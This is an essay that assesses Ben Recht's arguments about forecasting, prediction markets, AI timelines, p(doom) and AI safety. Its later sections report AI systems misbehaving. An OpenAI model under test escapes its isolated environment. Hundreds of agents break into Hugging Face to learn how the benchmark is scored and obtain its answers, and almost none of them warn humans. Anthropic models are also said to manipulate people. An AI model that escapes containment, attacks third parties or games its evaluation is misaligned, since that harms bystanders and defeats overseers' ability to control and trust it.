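Meehl's result needs certain conditions. There must be only a few possible outcomes, and the expert and the formula must get the same data, in a form a machine can read. The judge must also score both on their average over many cases, and Recht thinks this last condition rigs the game. Suppose we group together people whose data are identical, and a fraction $q$ of one group reoffends. Nothing in the data distinguishes the members, so a forecaster has to give them all the same probability $p$. If we grade by squared error, the group's average error is

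$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. If 30% of the group reoffends, a forecast of 30% has an average error of 0.21, and a forecast of 50% has an average error of 0.25. So the best forecast is the group's own rate, and the obvious estimate is the rate among similar people in the past.

An expert may know something the formula doesn't. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. He granted that experts can notice such things, but he still wanted to count how often their hunches came true, which means scoring experts the same way as the formula.

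Recht says the result holds "almost by definition", which slightly overstates it. The algebra shows that the ideal forecast is a rate, but not that a formula fitted to past prisoners will predict better than a psychiatrist on future ones, and sometimes the expert did better. Recht also warns that formulas become less accurate as populations change. His deeper objection is to letting the average decide everything, because someone up for parole cares about their own case.

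### Two ways to grade a forecaster

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The squared error above, averaged over many forecasts, is the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best by stating the true rate. Calibration is a separate test that compares stated probabilities with frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain.

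Suppose rainy and sunny days strictly alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days. His squared error is 0.25 each day, so his Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster has noticed the pattern and says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each sunny one. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.

Calibration can't distinguish them, though only one of them is informative. The economics blogger Decker (2026) makes the same complaint in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, arguing that a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning every game would be calibrated but useless.

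### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster can also pass such tests by keeping a record of past errors and correcting for them. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced this technique, called defensive forecasting, in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains it.

Take the easiest test, in which the average forecast must match the average outcome. Write $y = 1$ for rain and $y = 0$ for sun, and let $S$ be the running total of outcomes minus forecasts. If $S$ is positive, the forecasts have been too low so far, so forecast $p = 1$. Otherwise forecast $p = 0$. After the next outcome the square of the total becomes

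$$S^2 + 2S(y-p) + (y-p)^2.$$

The rule for choosing $p$ guarantees that the middle term is never positive, whatever the weather does. The last term is at most 1, so after $T$ days the square of the total is at most $T$, and the two averages differ by at most $1/\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 days that is one percentage point. (The true gap is smaller still.)

If the first forecast is 0, this procedure amounts to predicting that each day will repeat the day before. If rainy and sunny days alternate, it is wrong every day from the second day on. Its Brier score is close to 1, the worst possible score, yet it passes the test of averages almost perfectly.

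Harder tests need a more careful version:

1. Write the test as a list of running totals that should stay near zero, such as the forecaster's errors on days with similar forecasts or similar conditions.
2. Before each forecast, consider every probability $p$ from 0 to 1. For each one, add up the past errors, giving more weight to occasions that resemble this one.
3. If the errors show that forecasts near 1 have been too low, forecast 1. If those near 0 have been too high, forecast 0. Otherwise there is a $p$ in between at which the weighted errors cancel, so forecast that.
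4. Record the outcome and repeat.

With the right list and a little random rounding, this method produces calibrated forecasts, and with another list it produces a Brier score nearly as good as that of the best linear formula chosen in hindsight. Both guarantees hold however the outcomes arise, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

Perdomo and Recht say that the forecasts are only as good as the baseline they are measured against. Suppose again that rain and sun alternate. If the baseline is the best constant forecast, the procedure will score close to 0.25. If somebody supplies yesterday's weather as an input, the formula "one minus yesterday" is linear and perfect, so the procedure's score will approach 0. It will have matched the pattern without any information about clouds, but only because somebody thought to include that input.

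### Superforecasters and prediction markets

In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026), Recht applies this to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They advise beginners to find a set of similar past events, compute how often the outcome occurred, and adjust that rate for new information while checking their calibration. Recht says someone could write code to do this, even without a language model. He agrees that someone who understands a system should be able to predict it for a while, but he denies that predicting well proves understanding, and he offers defensive forecasting as the mathematical proof that it doesn't.

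The proof works against anyone who cites calibration as evidence of insight. It is weaker against someone who keeps beating rivals on the same questions, because the rivals could have done the same bookkeeping. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 Brier points, while prediction markets on sports beat it by 0.04. Alexander also places forecasters on a rough scale where 100 is perfect, an average person scores 0, the average of a crowd scores 25 and professionals score 35, though some of these numbers are back-of-the-napkin estimates.

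The gap between professionals and ordinary people looks like skill, but a flat 50% forecast is easy to beat, so the 0.13 doesn't show that professionals beat a good statistical formula. Researchers made that comparison in a 2010 study of sports and movie receipts, and markets improved on simple formulas by only 3% to 6%. Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep sports hard to predict, and that the markets' gain for sports was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' records.

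*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. This partly supports Recht, since a machine can evidently do the job, but these systems are specialized AIs rather than the simple code he claimed would be enough.

Recht is harsher about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and others read the price as a probability. In *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* (2026), he starts with a company that agrees on a price for corn before the harvest to protect itself against a bad year. Traders then buy and sell these agreements without wanting corn, and go on to trade contracts on stock prices, interest rates, and eventually any event at all. He concludes that prediction markets exist entirely for gambling, don't inform decisions, and don't produce probabilities "in any reasonable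 sense, in theory or in practice."

The evidence contradicts that last charge. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Events priced at a given percentage happened about that often across many subjects, although prices were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Recht's own seminar gives a reason to call such prices probabilities. *Every Day You See One More Card* (Recht, 2026) describes how the astronomer Edmond Halley used population tables to put a 25-year-old's odds of reaching 26 at about 80 to 1. Recht accepts those odds as a useful tool for pricing annuities, without a theory of who dies and why. Market prices that match frequencies can be called probabilities for the same reason. Calibration doesn't show, however, whether anyone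 makes better decisions because of these markets.

### AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) says charts and simulations give such work an "illusory objectivity". He compares it to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1970s study whose computer model, World3, predicted that a growing population would cause environmental collapse. He also borrows the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's criticism that technical forecasts shut out people who have a stake in a decision but lack the approved expertise.

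His more original argument is that AI scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts". Companies with trillions of dollars to spend have said what they want to build, and the scenario writers have written it down. If the predictions come true, it will mostly show that well-funded engineers can carry out a plan. Recht also says in *The Reverent in the Right* (2026) that many of the predictions had already happened by the time the scenario was published and many others have failed, including a predicted 30% rise in the stock market in 2026.

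A plan can still be good evidence about the future, especially when its backers have that much money. But money doesn't guarantee a research result, and Recht concedes that OpenAI did not foresee in 2016 how well automated coding would work. AI forecasters have to judge which parts of the plan will succeed and how soon.

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter.

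METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

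Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, so Recht has good reason to distrust the model's precision. The new dates also rest on uncertain evidence. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and several of the group's extrapolations draw on what AI companies report about themselves.

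But the model's forecast was too conservative. Alexander says AI is an anomaly for forecasters because the best of them, human and machine, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the year ended, and it solved one. Anyone who discounts AI forecasts because forecasters do badly should consider that the truth may be more extreme than they predict.

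### p(doom)

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford suggests that people state such numbers to avoid the complexity of the question.

P(doom) numbers are harder to justify than the forecasts Recht criticizes elsewhere. Burgess could count parolees, but there are no known past civilizations that built advanced AI to count. Without such cases, nobody can score the forecasts on average, and if the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to score them. Careful people could arrive at a p(doom) of 10% or 40%, and we would have no track record to help us decide whom to believe.

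People still have to decide which precautions to take. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ that otherwise happens with probability $p$. If we simply compare averages, the precaution is worth taking when $p > C/L$. Anyone who takes or rejects it acts as if $p were above or below that threshold, even if they never name a number. If a precaution costs a thousandth of the possible loss, people who say 1% and people who say 40% should both take it. Their disagreement matters only for expensive measures, such as stopping AI development for years, and nobody has a reliable $p$ for those.

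An estimate of how much a particular policy would change the danger would be more useful. Alexander says this is hard even for good forecasters. The answer to "If we do A, how likely is B?" can mislead, because whatever led people to choose A may also affect B. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on saved games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can change one decision and replay the consequences, which nobody can do with AI policy.

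### Stories and plans

Recht would rather have people imagine what could go wrong and prepare for it. *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026) draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that firefighters and other experts act on plausible stories built from experience, without calculating odds. Recht wants engineers to work the same way, by telling a story in which the system works, running the system until something contradicts the story, and then repairing both. He grants that numerical forecasts can be useful but says they come second, because "You can't assign a probability to a story you couldn't envision." In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* (2026), he adds that forecasting is passive and that people learn faster by intervening and running experiments.

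This is good advice for most engineering, but it fits extinction risk badly because nobody can repair a system after an accident that kills everyone. Recht himself says a design program ends when an outcome is too catastrophic to patch. Planners who can't afford to prepare for every story also have to decide which ones deserve the money. *AI 2027* is itself a story about what might happen. Its creators now use it to argue for a pause in frontier AI development, so they at least are not passively waiting for it to come true.

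Recht also argues that probabilities stop people from learning, because a forecaster can always say afterwards that the outcome had some chance of happening. Forecasters do sometimes say this, but because the AI Futures Project had committed to a number, it was able to publish the under-4% figure in November, write that its model had been wrong and list possible reasons.

### Has he made a forecast of his own?

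Recht's November posts on doom give no date or probability that anyone could later score. The predictions he did make that semester were mostly minor or joking. In August, he predicted that he would teach the seminar and blog about it, and he did. In December, he would not predict when he would teach it again, except to say it would be after 2027, by which time "everyone will have updated their timelines."

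A week before the November elections, Recht (2026) made a vague forecast of his own in *Off to the Races*, writing that "we all know" the Democrats would win "a bunch of seats". The *Economist* model he was mocking gave the party a 95% chance of taking the House of Representatives and a 56% chance of taking the Senate, which are forecasts specific enough for anyone to grade.

Recht would say that he offers diagnoses, which explain what AI companies want and why. He recommends a reading list he made in 2019. He says the essays on it predate GPT-2 and still describe those companies accurately, but he admits that none of the people who wrote them would have expected automated coding to work so well. Someone who relied on those essays in 2019 could have understood the companies' ambitions and still been unprepared for what they built.

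## Why does he reject talk of AGI and AI safety, and how good are the objections?

The essays on Recht's 2019 reading list are mostly about the people who build AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that engineers' fear of a godlike AI deflects their unease about capitalism and concentrated power. Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, criticizes the online culture around superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The historian Stephanie Dick describes how people have redefined intelligence as technology changed, and the ethicist David Leslie accuses AI safety advocates of fear-mongering in the language of science. In *The Reverent in the Right*, which appeared on November 19, 2026, Recht says these critiques "remain valid". (Two of the four essays actually came out after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, though before it released the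 full model.)

An essay about engineers' motives can stay true whatever they build later, so it is a poor guide to what their models can do or how dangerous they are. Recht makes separate claims about those questions. His view of the engineers has hardly changed, though he has changed his mind about the technology.

### Mechanized tradition

Recht set out his view of language models in *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Recht, March 2026), which discusses the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) by Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. Shalizi argued that generative AI retrieves information and combines it by formula. He also argued that human culture is formulaic and takes its formulas from tradition, so generative AI is mechanized tradition. One of Shalizi's slides takes an example from a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who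 estimated which training texts had most influenced a model's answers. He identifies the text in that example as Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

Recht explains why one would expect this. A model that learns to predict the next token from almost everything people have written will reproduce whatever recurs in that writing, including stereotypes, genres and coding conventions. Further training then skews the output. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's word "intellect" for the knowledge a society stores in shared habits and symbols, which outlives any one person's intelligence. Recht thinks generative AI mechanizes this knowledge, and writes that "Claude is not a person" but "a mechanized intellect." Shalizi liked this account enough to refer readers to it instead of writing his own.

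Both men draw on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which Shalizi co-wrote with three others. The article compares large models to earlier information systems such as print, instead of treating them as agents with minds of their own.

Recht illustrates the idea with an experiment that he also makes fun of. The French writer Raymond Queneau told the same short story in 99 styles, and Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 186 people to compare the published English versions with AI-written ones. People preferred the AI version 55% of the time without labels, 48% with correct labels, and 62% when the labels were swapped so that the AI text carried the human's name. Language models given the same survey chose the AI text 30% of the time under correct labels and 64% under swapped ones. Swapping the labels thus raised the preference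 for AI text by 14 points among people and 34 among models. Recht calls such surveys "woefully limited", but a model that has picked up and exaggerates people's bias toward human authors is a good example of mechanized tradition.

By November 2026 he was impressed with the technology. The day after the US midterm elections, Recht (2026) called it "truly amazing" in *Less Popular Than Coal* and said the AI companies had built, accidentally in his view, something he "would not have thought possible five years ago". Two weeks later he credited Anthropic with "completely remaking software engineering". He said the company might not have built superintelligence but had created "Super Stack Overflow", after the website where programmers answer each other's questions.

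Recht has left open how much more the models will improve. In March, he repeated a line from 2025 that places generative AI somewhere between productivity software and a science fiction revolution. He also argues that scaling, the practice of improving models by spending more on computing and data, requires exponential resources for exponential progress. This implies a slowdown when the money runs short, but not how capable the models will be by then. Progress also depends less on resources if AI does more of the research itself, as Lifland and colleagues estimate it already does at one company.

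### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, the day after the "Super Stack Overflow" post, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the primes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed it was valid.

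Nobody could have looked that proof up, so Recht's comparison was out of date within a day. The phrase "mechanized tradition" still applies, because mathematicians also learn their methods from earlier mathematicians and recombine them. But if recombining what people have written can settle the most famous problem in mathematics, the phrase describes only where such a system's output comes from and implies no limit on what it can do.

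Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, and that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

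Recht's own work with Davis supports part of this. The training they analyzed depends on reliable grading, and Lean grades mathematical proofs perfectly. AI research is partly similar because a training run gives a measurable result, but the runs are slow and expensive, and the score may miss what matters. So the proof makes the idea of AI improving itself much harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how fast that would happen.

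### What the word "AGI" does

In *Microconferences* (August 2026), Recht called "artificial intelligence", the name of his field, a marketing term that he loathes "with every ounce of my being" but finds useful because everyone uses it. He thinks "AGI" does more harm. In a 2025 post that he quotes in *The Reverent in the Right*, he wrote that the Silicon Valley "founder, funder, and engineer" imagine the AGI god as a more powerful version of themselves, with their own values, such as constant optimization and gathering resources.

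His evidence is a list in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) of six abilities that a rogue AI would need to escape human control: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. Recht says Anthropic is telling the public that it is building a machine to have these abilities. He is extending his point about design documents to Bostrom's book, and he adds that a critic who anticipated this deserves at least as much credit as a forecaster.

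This is a fair account of how talk of AGI works on investors and recruits, and it explains why he resists the word "inevitable". But it isn't an argument against AGI itself. People motivated by greed may still build a machine god, and Recht concedes that they have automated much of programming. He complains that the believers' term is vague, but he never says in these posts what would count as superintelligence, so the vagueness helps him too, since he can always say that the latest system isn't it.

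### The harm that safety researchers missed

In *The Banal Evil of AI Safety* (August 2025), Recht calls OpenAI's founding promise to build a safe AI that would benefit humanity "cynical". He says the people who worked on AI safety pondered an AI that kills everyone to make more paperclips, or a robot that kills your pet on its way to fetch your coffee. In his view, they ignored warnings, going back to the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, about what happens when people talk to machines that produce convincing text. He calls this blindness "unforgivable".

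He mentions a young adult who killed himself, an investor who had a public psychotic break, and people who grieved when a company changed the model they treated as a companion. He expects the reply that these are only anecdotes, so he also points to a randomized trial that he says shows chatbots make people miserable.

That same month, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to encouraging his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had deliberately designed the model to validate them. The complaint, quoted in NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*, alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". The same article cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly, though these figures don't show how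 many were harmed. OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, a month after the suit.

The timing supports Recht's charge against the company, but his charge against the ideas is weaker. In the paperclip story, a machine given a narrow goal sacrifices whatever the goal leaves out. If the Raines are right, their son's case fits that description closely, because a system built to keep users engaged kept engaging one who needed it to stop and get help. So a safety researcher can answer that the theory predicted this kind of failure and that companies failed to act on it. But the researchers chose the examples, and if they had spent less time on hypothetical machines and more on lonely teenagers, somebody might have tested for this failure before release.

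### The cheapest diet

*The Irrational Decision* traces the habit of mind behind such optimization to the 1940s. Mathematicians who were designing the first computers wanted them to act as ideal rational agents, and Recht argues that they settled on a peculiar definition of rationality in which every decision is a question of statistical risk. One lists the possible actions $a$ and the possible states of the world $s$, gives each state a probability $P(s)$ and each combination a loss $L(a,s)$, then picks the action with the smallest average loss,

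$$\sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s).$$

A simpler problem from the same decade, which Recht uses as an example, has no uncertainty in it at all. What is the cheapest diet that keeps a person healthy? Let $x_j$ be the amount of food $j$ to buy, $c_j$ its price, $a_{ij}$ the amount of nutrient $i$ it contains per unit, and $b_i$ the amount of that nutrient a person needs. The task is to

$$\text{minimize } \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij}x_j \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad x_j \ge 0.$$

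In 1945 the economist George Stigler used informed trial and error to look for the cheapest diet that would supply nine nutrients from a list of 77 foods. The diet he found cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried beans. Two years later George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the exact answer to such problems. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days in total applying it to Stigler's problem, and the diet they found cost 24 cents a year less than his.

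Hardly anyone would want to eat this. One can add limits on cabbage or a minimum amount of meat, but somebody has to decide what makes a meal worth eating, because the mathematics can't determine that. Dantzig found this out when he used a computer to plan his own diet and the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, the new result included 200 bouillon cubes a day.

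Recht accepts that this style of reasoning has helped make computers faster, run online commerce and regulate drugs. He objects to extending it to questions of politics and values, where people disagree about what to minimize. He wants people to keep making those decisions, using the computer as an aid.

The obvious objection is that people decide badly, as Meehl's comparisons showed, and that leaving a decision to human judgment often means leaving it to whoever is in charge. A formula's criteria are at least explicit, so others can challenge them. Recht's argument is strongest where people don't agree on the goal, and less persuasive for repeated decisions where almost everyone wants the same outcome.

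The vinegar diet also complicates Recht's contempt for the paperclip scenario. In both stories, a machine optimizes exactly what someone wrote down and produces something absurd because the person left something out. Dantzig could cross out vinegar when he saw the answer, but safety researchers worry about a machine that acts on its answer before anyone can correct it.

### Rules that people agree on in advance

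Recht accepts formal rules. In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025), he defends statistical tests as what he calls ex ante policy, meaning rules that people set before collecting the data and follow afterward. His main example is the clinical trial.

To see how this works, suppose a company gives a drug to $n = 1{,}000$ patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and agrees with the regulator beforehand to count heart attacks. If $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ are the shares of patients who have one on the placebo and on the drug, and $\bar p$ is their average, the test computes

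$$z = \frac{\hat p_0 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

and the drug passes if $z$ is at least 1.96. With 100 heart attacks on the placebo and 70 on the drug, $z$ is 2.4 and the drug passes. With 80 on the drug, $z$ is 1.6 and it fails.

Statisticians have argued for decades about what such a number can show about the truth. Recht thinks one can set that argument aside, because the number is used to give the company and the regulator a clear rule that neither can change after seeing the result. This fits his definition of evaluation, which also requires someone to state an expectation first.

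The same approach could cover some of the harms described in *The Banal Evil of AI Safety*. Before releasing a chatbot, a company could be required to state how the chatbot should respond to a suicidal user over weeks of conversation, and what failure rate would block the release. The approach would work less well for dangers that nobody has thought of, because a rule written in advance has to list the outcomes it counts.

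### Who should decide about AI

Recht distrusts technical argument altogether on the larger questions. In *The Doom Franchise* he adopts science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz's view that research adds uncertainty instead of removing it, because two scientists who want to disagree can always find another experiment to run. People with opposing values stick to their own forecasts, and eventually those with power decide anyway. Recht applies this argument to climate activists as well, though he sympathizes with them more.

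He trusts elections more, calling them "muddled" but probably the only real measurement of public opinion. In November 2026, Americans voted on nearly fifty measures about building data centers, and the next day all of them looked likely to limit construction. He takes this as proof that Americans hate AI. But some voters may only object to noisy buildings that employ few people, as he partly admits. Regulators also can't learn from a vote against a data center what to require of the models inside it.

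He makes more specific requests of people in the industry. He wants employees of AI companies to stand up to their employers and demand a better direction, and he says an open letter doesn't count. He urges his newly rich friends at Anthropic to quit and help build truly open models, so that outsiders can do "safety auditing and science in the public square". This is in tension with Sarewitz's view that more science never settles anything, although an audit can establish what a model did even if people then disagree about what to do. Also, nobody can recall an open model after release if an audit finds something dangerous.

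### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the model's guardrails for the test. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how the model escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers. METR investigated in August and concluded that the model seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

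*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, cites records of 1,206 agents involved in some way. About 700 took part in the attack. At least twenty considered whether to join in this or other cheating, and three considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

Recht wrote about the year's incidents in *Less Popular Than Coal*, saying that big AI companies had been "caught committing felonious cybercrimes all summer". He attributes the crimes to the companies, which is consistent with his other views. If Claude is not a person, neither is an OpenAI agent, and the company that ran the agent should answer for what it did. A company that could blame its software would have less reason to be careful.

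Holding OpenAI responsible doesn't explain what went wrong, though. OpenAI wanted a model that could hack, which fits Recht's point about design documents, but nobody at the company told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A design document can't explain behavior that the designers didn't want. Even a company that feared prosecution would need to know how to stop its agents from doing this, and finding that out is a large part of what AI safety researchers do.

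The incident also makes the coffee-fetching robot look less implausible, since hundreds of agents with a narrow task harmed a bystander in pursuit of a score. Bostrom's list included hacking and also manipulating people, which Anthropic's models did in a separate incident. The view of AI as a cultural technology is also harder to defend, because these agents acted on their own, whereas a book does nothing until somebody reads it.

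None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), written by people who work at or with Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes that case in stages. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that very capable AI will pursue goals, that with current methods those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that such a system would be lethal. The Riemann proof is evidence for the first stage, and the break-in shows that today's agents already pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Neither is much evidence for the last stage, since breaking into a company is a long way from overpowering humanity. Recht can reasonably say that the argument still depends on a machine nobody has seen.

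His opponents largely agree with him about secrecy. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, complain that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, that the company only partly disclosed this at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that the situation was much worse than the company had implied. Outside auditors with real access might have caught this sooner.

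Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, combines the two positions. He resigned in August to join METR, and he writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. Recht could have made most of these criticisms. But Benton also believes that AI agents smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years and that humanity may not survive them. He sees the companies' bad incentives as a reason to take that danger more seriously.
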